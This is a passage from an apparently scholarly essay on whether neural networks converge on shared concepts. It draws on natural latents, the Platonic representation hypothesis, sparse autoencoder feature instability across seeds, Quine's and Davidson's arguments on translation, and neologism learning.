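In a simple example, a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with both possibilities equally probable at the start. Alice and Bob see two batches of 1,000 flips, and Alice uses the coin's bias as her latent. Mediation holds exactly, because once the bias is known, the first batch gives no further information about the second. Redundancy very nearly holds, because either batch is almost always enough to identify the bias. A 60% coin gives 600 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 15.5, so the chance of 500 or fewer is below one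 in a hundred million. Even if Bob's latent is a copy of the first batch, Alice can recover the bias from it by counting the heads.

If each observation is only a single flip, mediation still holds, but redundancy fails. One head raises the probability of the 60% coin only from 50% to 60%, which leaves 0.97 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the bias. Bob can use the first flip as his latent and predict the second as well as anyone who has seen only the first, but nobody can work out the bias from that flip. The coin and Alice's concept of it are the same in both cases, so whether Bob's concepts must contain hers depends on how much evidence each observation provides.

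In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a coin could have any bias from 0 to 1. They treated the side that comes up more often in the first batch of flips as redundant, rather than the exact bias, because 1,000 flips determine the bias only to within about 0.03. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that side, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem allows for such errors and implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

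Something similar applies to whales. Let X₁ be an animal's skeleton and X₂ its behaviour, and suppose an expert can tell from either one whether the animal is a mammal and whether it lives in water. Both facts then satisfy redundancy. The proof uses only the redundancy of Alice's latent and the mediation of Bob's, so any latent that fully explains the connection between skeletons and behaviour must determine both facts. A learner with such a latent has the information to group animals by ancestry or by habitat, and the theorem doesn't favour either grouping.

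The theorem also has demanding assumptions. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions and divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and Bob's latents must account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Even when Λ can be worked out from M in principle, doing so may still be hard, and Bob's network might not contain anything that a researcher would recognise as Λ. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to represent natural latents directly, because these contain the least information needed for mediation, but they offer this only as an intuition.

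### Whether shared data explains the convergence

A simpler explanation for the evidence is that people made all the training data. They photograph things that interest them, at a scale that suits their eyes, and write about the same things. A model trained on pictures of cars and a model trained on sentences about cars both learn patterns in how people deal with cars. On this account, the models are converging on a human point of view, and networks trained only on simulations of quantum physics or maps of distant galaxies might converge on something quite different. The models also all tend towards simple solutions, which could make them agree for reasons unrelated to the world. Huh and colleagues concede part of this, noting that researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning, which could itself produce human-like representations.

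One reply is that scientific models also develop similar representations, which training on everyday photographs and captions can't explain. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some had learned from chemical formulas written as text, others from the positions of atoms in three dimensions. Their representations were significantly aligned, and the alignment increased as the models' performance improved.

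Defenders of the shared-data explanation can answer that scientists chose which molecules to record, and with which instruments and theories, so combining many such datasets would broaden the human view of the world without going beyond it. Astronomy offers an independent check because, as *The Platonic Universe* (2025) points out, physics provides an external standard for judging what the models have learned. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) applied a strict test to 36 models, checking whether a formula that predicts a physical quantity from representations of one sky survey would also work for another. Agreement about neighbours and distances didn't make the models' final representations interchangeable in this way, nor did it identify the best layers for predicting physical quantities.

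A deeper objection is that physicists themselves use different concepts at different scales, such as rays of light at one and waves at another, and the theories don't always merge smoothly where they meet. Even temperature depends on a decision to ignore the motion of individual molecules. Wentworth and Lorell can reply that the chaotic motion of the molecules makes temperature a good summary, whoever is measuring. This reply is strong for observers who divide the gas into portions of a similar size, but Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that observers agree on this, so it can't show that every learner would divide the gas that way.

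For pictures and captions, both explanations predict the same result, so the evidence doesn't favour either. The results for molecules give some support to the view that the world itself pushes models towards the same concepts. A better test would use models whose data came from different scales and shared as little human selection as possible.

### What similar representations are about

Even perfect agreement between two networks would not settle what their representations are about. Landau and Keren distinguish a modest and a strong reading of the Platonic hypothesis. The modest reading is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. The strong reading is that they are discovering the structure of reality, much as convergent realists in the philosophy of science believe that successive theories get closer to the truth. Landau and Keren accept that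 alignment scores can support the modest reading, but argue that the strong one needs a theory of what gives a state its content, because similarity between networks doesn't solve Fodor's disjunction problem. If both networks respond to horses in poor light as they do to dogs, their representations will match, but the match won't show whether this response is an error.

Huh and colleagues can avoid much of this by keeping to the modest reading. Their definition of a representation of reality as a model of the probabilities of events allows that reading. But their idealised proof has the same limitation. It pairs every picture with one caption, so the similarities would be the same whether a state stood for the event, the picture or the words.

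In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) asked what machine-learning researchers assume about the structures in networks. Culcu classified papers by whether they treat these structures as discovered in the world or as constructed by the design, the data and the training. Three of the five papers fell into the second group, which Culcu calls structural idealism, and none treated the structures as real features of nature. Culcu concluded that the field had overwhelmingly adopted the constructive view. Five papers can't support that conclusion, especially since one person classified them all and chose them partly for how easy they were to follow. They also date from 2016 to 2020, before the Platonic hypothesis. Even if networks do construct their representations, they could all end up with the same ones if, given how the world is, only one construction worked.

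### What convergence would leave to choose

Carnap expected different purposes to favour different frameworks. In Steinberger's formula, full convergence would mean that one framework had the highest total under almost any set of weights. Huh and colleagues' argument from many tasks gives some support to this kind of convergence, but they limit it to general-purpose systems and allow that a shortcut may be better for a special purpose. Licensing boats and nets is a special purpose, so the agency could reasonably go on counting whales as fish even if every general-purpose model grouped them with cows.

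Convergence wouldn't show that models choose their concepts. Two networks can settle on the same grouping because nothing else predicts as well, without considering any alternatives. But convergence is also compatible with choice, because a person can have a reason for adopting a concept that the world favours. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists look for natural latents so that their concepts will survive changes of theory. A physicist who knows several ways to describe a gas can choose to describe it by its temperature because any later theory that fully explains the same observations will be able to express that concept. Carnap would have recognised this as a practical reason for choosing a language, but a network can come to represent temperature without having any reason to.

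Researchers have found a weaker convergence. Models' representations are most alike in their broad groups, less alike in fine distinctions and least alike in distances. In the toy whale space, only the distances determine whether the whale is grouped with the tuna or the cow, so this weaker convergence leaves that question open. Biologists and fishery officials have good reasons to group the whale differently, and a model's grouping may depend on its training objective or even its random starting weights.

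## Whether a model has one definite set of concepts

The toy whale space had labeled features, with one direction for living in water and another for being a mammal. A real network's features have no labels, so researchers have to infer them. If two different lists of features account equally well for everything the network does, there may be no fact about which list is the network's own, a problem Quine also raised about people. In that case, it would make little sense to ask whether the network's framework is chosen or fixed.

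### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a case Quine imagined, in which a translator works among speakers of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests her guess by pointing at other animals and asking "gavagai?" The speaker says yes to rabbits and no to an owl. A second translator guesses that the word means "undetached rabbit part", such as an ear still on the rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, so the speaker's answers support both guesses.

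The first translator could try to show that "gavagai" means a whole rabbit by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would fit rabbit parts too, because her rival can take the local words she translates as "is the same as" to mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Fodor and Gareth Evans tried to strengthen the test, and Quine's defenders replied that a rival translator can always make further adjustments.

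Quine's more general argument uses proxy functions. A proxy function pairs every object with some other object, and the translator then reinterprets every predicate to match. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, the function pairs each physical object with its complement, which is all of space and time except that object. In the sentence "This whale is a mammal", "this whale" then refers to everything except the whale, and "is a mammal" means "is everything except some mammal". The two changes cancel out, so the sentence is true in the same circumstances as before. Asking the speaker what she meant doesn't settle which reading is right, because the translator can reinterpret her answer in the same way.

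Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables. Quine replied that even if someone had settled every physical fact, the rival translations would all still fit, so no fact would make one of them right. *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz 2005) identifies a premise that this conclusion depends on, which is that reference is determined only by people's use of language, understood as outward behaviour. Proxy functions show that this use fits many different assignments of objects to words, but reference is indeterminate only if nothing else determines it. Fodor and Dretske rejected the premise when they explained content by causes and functions. The philosopher David Lewis rejected it for another reason. He thought that some classes of things are more natural than others and that the right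 interpretation assigns words to the more natural classes, which would favour reading "rabbit" as referring to rabbits rather than to the rest of the universe.

Researchers who study a neural network have far more to go on than Quine's translator, since they can read every weight and record every activation. The proxy problem still comes back as arithmetic. Write an activation as h = Az, where the columns of A are the features' directions and z lists their strengths. For any invertible matrix R,

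h = (AR⁻¹)(Rz)

This gives new directions and new strengths, and the changes cancel out as they did in the whale sentence. Researchers need a further requirement to settle on one list, and they usually choose sparsity, meaning that only a few features should account for any one input. Sparsity plays much the same role here as Lewis's naturalness.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and works out a strength for every feature on its list. It multiplies x by a table of weights, adds a constant for each feature, and replaces negative results with zero:

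f = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list is usually much longer than the activation, with 8,192 features for 512 numbers in one of the experiments below. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer or weaker features. Researchers fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making directions longer and strengths smaller. A newer design, TopK, has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero. After training, a person or a language model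 reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a label for it.

A small example in two dimensions shows how two lists of features can tie. Suppose a model's activations for the whale, the tuna, the cow and the hen are at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its activations for the more general terms "sea creature", "land animal", "mammal" and "non-mammal" lie on the axes, 1.41 from the origin. List A has four features, for water, land, mammal and non-mammal. List B also has four, one pointing at each species.

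| Term | Activation | Rebuilt from list A | Rebuilt from list B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | (1, 1) | 1 × water + 1 × mammal | 1.41 × whale |
| Tuna | (1, −1) | 1 × water + 1 × non-mammal | 1.41 × tuna |
| Sea creature | (1.41, 0) | 1.41 × water | 1 × whale + 1 × tuna |
| Mammal | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 × mammal | 1 × whale + 1 × cow |

The other four terms follow the same pattern. Both lists rebuild all eight activations perfectly, and in both the strengths add up to 13.7, so they have the same loss. An analyst using list A would report that the model represents a whale as an aquatic mammal, while an analyst using list B would report that it represents a sea creature as a mixture of whale and tuna. Training can't easily move from one list to the other, because a list rotated halfway between them has a higher total, 14.8. Training will probably end at whichever list is closer to the random starting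 weights.

The result changes again if the list has room for eight features. The autoencoder can then give each term its own feature, which lowers the total to 11.3. The penalty favours this list even though whales and tuna no longer share an active feature.

### Different seeds, different lists

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often this happens in practice. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. An algorithm then paired each feature in one list with a feature in the other so as to make the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity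 is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles.)

For Pythia 160M, a small language model, two autoencoders produced lists of about 33,000 features that had 42% in common. For the larger Llama 3 8B, two lists of 131,000 features had only 30% in common. Adding more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical list still appeared in none of the other eight.

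Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its behaviour well. The feature it was matched with in the second autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on fragments of longer words. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder would have had no reason to think the model had a feature for those country names.

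Paulo and Belrose concluded that a feature list is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than an inventory of what the model really uses. They traced the differences between lists to the loss, which has many separate low points, like the two toy lists. Autoencoders trained with the sparsity penalty produced lists that agreed with each other more than lists from TopK autoencoders did. Agreement also rose with longer training and fell with longer lists.

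### Neither complete nor atomic

Researchers choose the length of the list before training. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues asked whether some length gives the right set of features in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They called a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (leaving nothing out) and atomic (with no feature made of simpler ones), and they tested completeness and atomicity separately.

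To test whether a list was complete, they moved features into it from a longer list, which they called stitching. If adding a feature reduces the reconstruction error, the shorter list was missing something. If the error rises, the shorter list already covered that information, which is now included twice. Their eight lists for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. The 1,536-feature list had a feature for the phrase "make sure" with no close match in the 768-feature list, and the shorter list reconstructed activations especially poorly where that phrase occurred. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the shorter list, and adding features of this kind tended to reduce the error.

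Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a long list, treating each direction as if it were an activation. This "meta-autoencoder" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled features learned directly in shorter lists.

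There is strong evidence that short lists are incomplete, because the extra features carry information that the short list had lost. The evidence about atomicity is weaker, because the meta-autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. It is also a sparse autoencoder, so the parts it finds could depend on its own length and seed. And a model could respond to Einstein in a way that it doesn't respond to any combination of German, famous and scientific, even if the direction for Einstein lies close to the sum of the directions for those three.

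### What stays the same from run to run

With only two lists, nobody can tell whether an unshared feature is rare or just missed by one run. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if it turned up in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it turned up in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%, because Paulo and Belrose used other models and longer lists, and required the encoder weights to match as well as the decoder directions.

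Removing random sets of stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Removing unstable ones hardly affected either, even though the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. On this evidence, the features that change with the seed are mostly about spelling and punctuation. Changing the seed would therefore be more likely to affect a feature for words containing "wh" than one for whales.

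The unstable features lay in a smaller region of the activation space than the stable ones, and the region from one run closely fitted the unstable features from another. Different runs apparently used different axes for the same space, as lists A and B do for the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial 32-dimensional data that they built from 100 features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the region they shared was still recognisable.

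An autoencoder could produce stable features whatever it was trained on, so the researchers repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, but many of the remaining features still received labels that scored well. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that a feature belongs to the model, and weaker evidence than the feature's reappearance.

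Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that measurements from a single run can predict which features will reappear in other runs. They used Pythia-70m and three seeds at each of three settings of k, the number of features active at once. With k = 64, 64% of features were stable, compared with 56% with k = 128 and only 3% with k = 256. Six easily computed measurements from one run could rank a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time with k = 64. The best single measurement was how close a feature lay to its ten nearest neighbours among the features from the same run. Crowded features reappeared more often than isolated ones, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because there would be few places an autoencoder could put an isolated feature.

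Crowding could produce false matches, since a crowded feature might pass the 0.7 threshold by lying near some other feature in the second list. This happens in the toy example, where each direction in list A is 45 degrees from one in list B, a cosine similarity of 0.71, so the two lists would count as the same. Accidental matches are much less likely in hundreds of dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. Lim and colleagues also checked whether matched features were active on the same words. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. In the toy example, the water feature and the whale feature correlate at only 0.54. So most of the stable features in Pythia-70m seem to be the same features found again.

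### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argued that a model does have one basic list of features. They assumed that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from a list of M, that the features are distinct enough for their strengths to be worked out from the activation, and that the features occur in every possible combination. Under these assumptions, they proved that no other list of M features can represent every activation using at most K features each, and that no list of any length can do so using fewer than K. A shorter list would need at least 2K features for some activations.

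Their informal example is a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until she needs to describe a tree in a field, which she then has to call a "sidewalktree" with a "nosidewalk". She would have done better with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

The theorem does not apply to Lists A and B. With K = 2, its proof requires any four features to point in independent directions, which is impossible in a plane. The 20 artificial features that Gerasimov and colleagues put in one plane break the same condition. The theorem therefore rules out by assumption the kind of crowding that may cause the instability.

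Peng and colleagues also proved that an autoencoder whose list of features is too short should still find the most common atomic features, if k is set suitably. To test this, they used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and trained autoencoders with lists of 512 to 131,072 features.

- **Length:** Common features should survive in longer lists. About 70% of the directions in lists of 4,096 had a match in every longer list.
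- **Data:** Lists trained on different texts should overlap. They had between 26% and 59% of their directions in common. Principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variation, never managed more than 15%, and its median was 1%.
- **Hierarchy:** Long lists should contain both broad features and narrow ones. The longest lists were the best at recovering features at every level of three known hierarchies, one of which was a classification of species.

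The third result concerns an old complaint that broad features split into narrow ones and vanish in longer lists. In one model, a feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the list grew, then recovered in the longest lists. The dip disappeared when the researchers raised k, the number of active features allowed per text, for the shorter lists, so the splitting may come from setting k too low.

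These results support the theory but don't establish it. The proof guarantees that features will be recovered if they are common enough, but it gives no threshold, so it doesn't predict a figure like 70%. A pattern in the texts could also recur in lists of every length without being one of the model's basic units.

Nested categories cause a further difficulty, which Peng and colleagues state themselves. Every whale is a mammal, so a whale feature never occurs without a mammal feature, and the assumption about combinations fails. If m and w are the strengths of the two features and a and b are their directions, then for any positive number λ,

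m·a + w·b = (m + λw)·a + w·(b − λa)

The right-hand side subtracts some of the "mammal" direction from the whale direction and makes the mammal feature stronger to compensate. Both versions are active on exactly the same inputs. So even if the theory is true, it determines when a model's whale feature is active but not the feature's direction.

### In the model or in the tool

The lists may disagree because the model has definite features that autoencoders fail to find, or because it has no definite features, at least in some parts of its activation space. This is close to the dispute between Chomsky and Quine about whether translators lack evidence for which translation is correct or there is no fact about which one is.

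Differences between autoencoders' results can come from the autoencoders themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues specified the 20 features in their artificial data, yet the autoencoders still produced different results. Instability also depends on the autoencoder's design. On GPT-2, 0.3% of features were unstable in an autoencoder with the sparsity penalty, compared with 10% in a TopK autoencoder with about as many active features, but the autoencoder with the penalty reconstructed the activations less accurately. Agreement between runs isn't enough to show that a model has one definite set of concepts. Principal component analysis gives the same result every time on the same data, but Peng and colleagues found that its result changes almost completely when the data changes.

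In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tried to build an autoencoder that is identifiable, meaning that separate training runs give nearly the same list of features and nearly the same feature strengths for each input. The second condition is needed because two encoders can share a list and still use it differently. With all eight features in the toy example, an encoder can rebuild "sea creature" from its own feature or from the ones for whale and tuna. They proved that separate runs must nearly agree on both the list and the strengths if the reconstruction error is low, the features that occur together are distinct enough, and the combinations of features are varied enough.

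The full version allowed negative strengths, discouraged features from being too alike, and used a more powerful encoder. On artificial data built from 4,096 random features, almost the same features were active in different runs (an overlap of 0.997, compared with 0.11 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder). On activations from Pythia-160M, the overlap was only 0.38, slightly worse than TopK's 0.40, even though the full version had the lowest error. A simpler version that allowed negative strengths but made neither of the other changes reached 0.63.

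Nelson and colleagues attributed the gap to the training process getting stuck. That may be right, but it would also appear if Pythia's activations were not sums of features from any fixed list. One way to find out is to keep improving the tool. If the error on a real model can be brought close to zero with few, distinct features per input, the proof implies that the lists will converge and that the instability came from the tool. If the error levels off however good the training is, there is probably no exact list. Leask and colleagues' figures for GPT-2 don't settle the question. The error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, but the last doubling of the list reduced it by only 0.07.

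Experiments on the model itself would be more direct. Researchers could take a plane in which the lists disagree, push activations in many directions within it, and record how the model's predictions change. Suppose pushing towards "water" affects only predictions about swimming, pushing towards "mammal" affects only predictions about milk, and every direction in between affects both. Then the model's later layers use list A, and an autoencoder that returned list B was wrong. If no direction stands out, the model uses the plane as a whole, and the analyst chooses the axes. The later layers might also use both lists, with one direction for "swims" and another for "harpoon", and so have two overlapping frameworks. In OthelloGPT, a similar intervention showed that the network uses the distinction between "mine" and "yours".

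Until researchers have run such tests widely, the most reasonable view is that the answer varies within a single model. The stable half of GPT-2's feature list looks definite, since it reappears under almost any seed, depends on the model's training, and carries most of the information. The unstable features lie in a definite region, but the axes within it may not be definite. Lewis expected something similar for people. He thought an interpreter who knew every physical fact about a speaker would still face some mild indeterminacy, such as whether a word referred to rabbits or to brief stages of rabbits, but that no two good interpretations would differ radically.

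### Whose choice it is

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try lists of several lengths and use whichever suits the task. Carnap also thought that people should choose a framework for its usefulness, but he meant a language they would speak themselves. An analyst is choosing a language to describe a model, which works the same way whichever list she picks. She is more like Quine's translator, who in practice picks "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part" because it makes conversation easier.

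Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a speaker to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Some feature lists differ only in this way. Lists A and B contain the same information, and anyone with one can work out the other. The same may often be true of the unstable features in GPT-2. The shorter list, which omits "make sure", is a worse description because the missing information can't be recovered from the rest of the list.

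The analyst's choice of feature list can still affect what people conclude about a model. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats whales as fish might find a feature for sea creatures in one list and only separate features for whales and tuna in another. She could reasonably use either list to search for problems. But before reporting that the model has no general category of sea creature, she should check that the category is also missing from lists with other random seeds and lengths, and that pushing activations in its direction has no effect of its own.

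## Whether a model's concepts could be untranslatable into ours

When researchers can't find an English label for a feature, it may only need a longer description, or it might stand for something that no human language can express. If most of a model's features were of the second kind, people could neither learn its conceptual framework nor argue with it. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that nobody can make sense of a framework that foreign.

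### Davidson's argument

Davidson was answering writers such as the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who thought that the Hopi language organised experience in a way English could not match, and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists in different traditions live in different worlds. Davidson pointed out that Whorf explained Hopi in English and that Kuhn described older science in modern terms. People can compare two points of view only by locating both in a common system, so views that can be compared are not completely foreign to each other.

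Donald Davidson's first premise is that two languages express the same conceptual scheme if people can translate one into the other. A different scheme therefore requires a failure of translation, which could be total or partial.

A quick argument against total failure of translation is that any evidence that nobody could translate some noises is equally evidence that they aren't speech. Davidson accepted this conclusion but wanted more support for it, because otherwise it looks like a decision to reserve the word "language" for what we can translate. One supporting reason is that speaking requires detailed beliefs and intentions, and an interpreter can hardly attribute those to a speaker without translating her words. A chain of translations wouldn't show that an untranslatable language exists either. Suppose we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can make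 nothing of Plutonian. Our only evidence that Saturnians can translate it would be that a Saturnian seemed to say he was doing so, and we would then have reason to wonder whether we had understood him.

Davidson also looked for a way to recognise a language without relying on translation. Defenders of conceptual schemes usually said that a scheme organises the world or experience, or that it fits them. But only something with several parts can be organised. Organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and someone told to leave them alone wouldn't know how to organise it. A language that organises the world must likewise pick out objects, and we could tell that it did so only if it picked out many of the same objects as ours.

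Davidson argued that fitting all possible evidence amounts to being true, so an alien conceptual scheme would be "largely true but not translatable". He doubted that anyone understands truth in a language independently of translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for German, for example, to imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", where "snow is white" translates the German sentence.

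Partial failure of translation raises a different problem, because an interpreter has to work out what a speaker means and what the speaker believes at the same time. Davidson's example uses two similar kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl. A ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the boat, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second is more plausible, but you can conclude this only by assuming that he is right about most other things. Davidson called this assumption charity and thought that interpretation couldn't start without it. An interpreter can therefore identify disagreement only by assuming a lot of agreement, and no general principle settles whether a disagreement is a difference in concepts or in beliefs.

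Davidson thought that if nobody can make sense of conceptual schemes being different, nobody can make sense of their being the same either, so he didn't conclude that all speakers share one scheme.

### Concepts that nobody recognises

The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that Davidson had confused what people can recognise with what exists. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They couldn't translate adults' talk about general relativity, and a philosopher among them who followed Davidson would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to translate. Adults could be in the same position relative to some other mind. This possibility defeats any claim that untranslatable concepts are impossible. Nagel's example also suggests what evidence for such concepts might look like, since people with a mental age of nine could still notice that the adults' satellites worked.

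Another weakness in Davidson's argument is that people can learn a concept they can't yet translate. An English speaker in 1600 had no words with which to translate "electron", but could have learned the concept by studying some physics. Davidson could correctly reply that the lessons would depend on words the speaker already had, but even so, a failure of translation may show only that the speaker hasn't learned the concept yet.

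*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that Davidson limited his interpreter to evidence from behaviour. Researchers can also look inside a network. If pushing its activations in some direction reliably changed how it sorted animals, and no English phrase matched the new sorting, that would be good evidence of a category without a translation, even if the network never produced a word for it.

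*Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) studies such mismatches in a controlled setting, using two artificial lexicons with deliberately incompatible categories. A language model played the native speaker of each, and a scripted program had to translate between them. A false translation could agree with the correct one in every scene shown so far. When the program chose which scenes to ask about, no false translations remained in any of 50 artificial worlds. However, the researchers had written both lexicons, so they could check each translation exactly and had the common system that Davidson thought any comparison needs.

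### Alien contents

Cappelen and Dever (2024) argued in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that AI systems could have contents that no human language expresses. They imagine a community in which people have started to die younger. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic logs, and identifies a crucial factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor may be an unnamed disease, or it may cut across categories like "disease" and "violence" so much that people don't know what sort of thing to look for.

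There are two replies to Davidson's argument against untranslatable concepts. The first is that people might recognise that a system sorts things intelligently and still find that none of their own categories sort them the same way. Davidson could accept this as a local failure of translation, since people would have identified the objects being sorted. The second, stronger reply is that his method relies on a speaker's beliefs and desires to work out meanings, and an AI system may have neither. Davidson would probably say that such a system isn't speaking, but its outputs could still carry information that people use.

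Cappelen and Dever also think that something unfamiliar could determine what a system's outputs mean. On one popular theory, a human speaker's "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of earlier uses leads back to him. When GPT-3, an early language model, wrote "snow is white", the conventions of English may have fixed the meaning, or it may have depended on how Common Crawl, the web archive used in its training, extracted and stored text. Whether a system's contents are unfamiliar is independent of whether what determines them is unfamiliar, so a system could have familiar contents for unfamiliar reasons.

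This freedom needs a limit, or else anyone could claim that the arrangement of a pet rock's quartz crystals means it is snowing. Cappelen and Dever set the limit by asking what contents are for, and they use recessions as an analogy. An economy without money or banks could have a recession if barter slowed down, but not if everyone needed a haircut, because needing a haircut has nothing to do with economic growth. Contents help to explain and assess what a system does, and the rock's crystals play no such role.

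Cappelen and Dever see two ways to communicate with a system that has alien contents. "Bridging" means finding a human content that does a similar job. For example, "ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so neither translates the other exactly, but a listener who swaps them will understand most of what matters. "Integration" means adopting the system's own category. People could define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature makes the system's red light flash", but that would tell them no more than pointing at the light. For real integration, "gloobish" has to mean the feature itself, and Cappelen and Dever leave open what relationship with the system would achieve this.

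Their case shows that alien contents are possible, and GPT-3's fluent English doesn't rule them out. But the case gives little reason to expect them throughout a language model, because the examples that fit it best are systems that look for patterns in data no person has categorised.

### Fazi's self-enclosed worlds

M. Beatrice Fazi argued more boldly in a 2024 article that language models produce real language by synthesis, combining many elements into a unified whole, much as Immanuel Kant thought the mind does. She thinks that a language model's words don't refer to anything outside it, because it has no senses, and that it builds "not the world as such but a world". It can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but not with memories of childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

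Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, accepts that models synthesise language but uses Davidson to deny that they create separate worlds. A separate world would require translation to fail, yet translation is one of the things language models do best. Readers can also call a particular output false only because they take most of the output to be about the same things they talk about. Nobody can translate a network's lists of numbers or a brain's electrical activity into English sentences, and Denson thinks this is because neither is a language.

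Denson is right about the text that models produce. If a chatbot writes that whales have gills, a reader checks the claim against whales, not against something in a world private to the chatbot. His comparison with brains is less conclusive, because an internal state can represent something without being a sentence, as OthelloGPT's state for "mine" does. Denson also concedes that users don't normally think a model believes what it writes, whereas Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences a speaker holds true. So Denson keeps Davidson's background of agreement but has to explain it differently. He attributes it partly to the people whose writing went into the training data, though he thinks training radically transforms that writing.

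### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argued that people need new words because people and machines divide up the world differently. Their examples come from board games. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and people still lack the general idea behind it. In chess, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts beyond human knowledge from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

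Hewitt and colleagues concede that people may be able to describe anything with enough existing words, but argue that long descriptions are hard to use and combine. English speakers could do without "house", but then they would have trouble forming "houseboat" and "courthouse". Their case is therefore about convenience, which Carnap would have recognised, and it doesn't require any concept to be untranslatable.

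Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to add words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else with it. The method, neologism learning, changes only one such list:

1. The researchers add a new token to the vocabulary and give it the embedding of a neutral word, such as "accurate" or "single".
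2. They collect questions and end each with a request such as "Give me a ~new answer", where "~new" is the new token.
3. They pair each question with a chosen answer that shows the intended concept, such as a one-sentence answer, and a rejected answer that shows the model's usual behaviour.
4. They adjust the new embedding to make the chosen answers more probable, and keep every other weight frozen.

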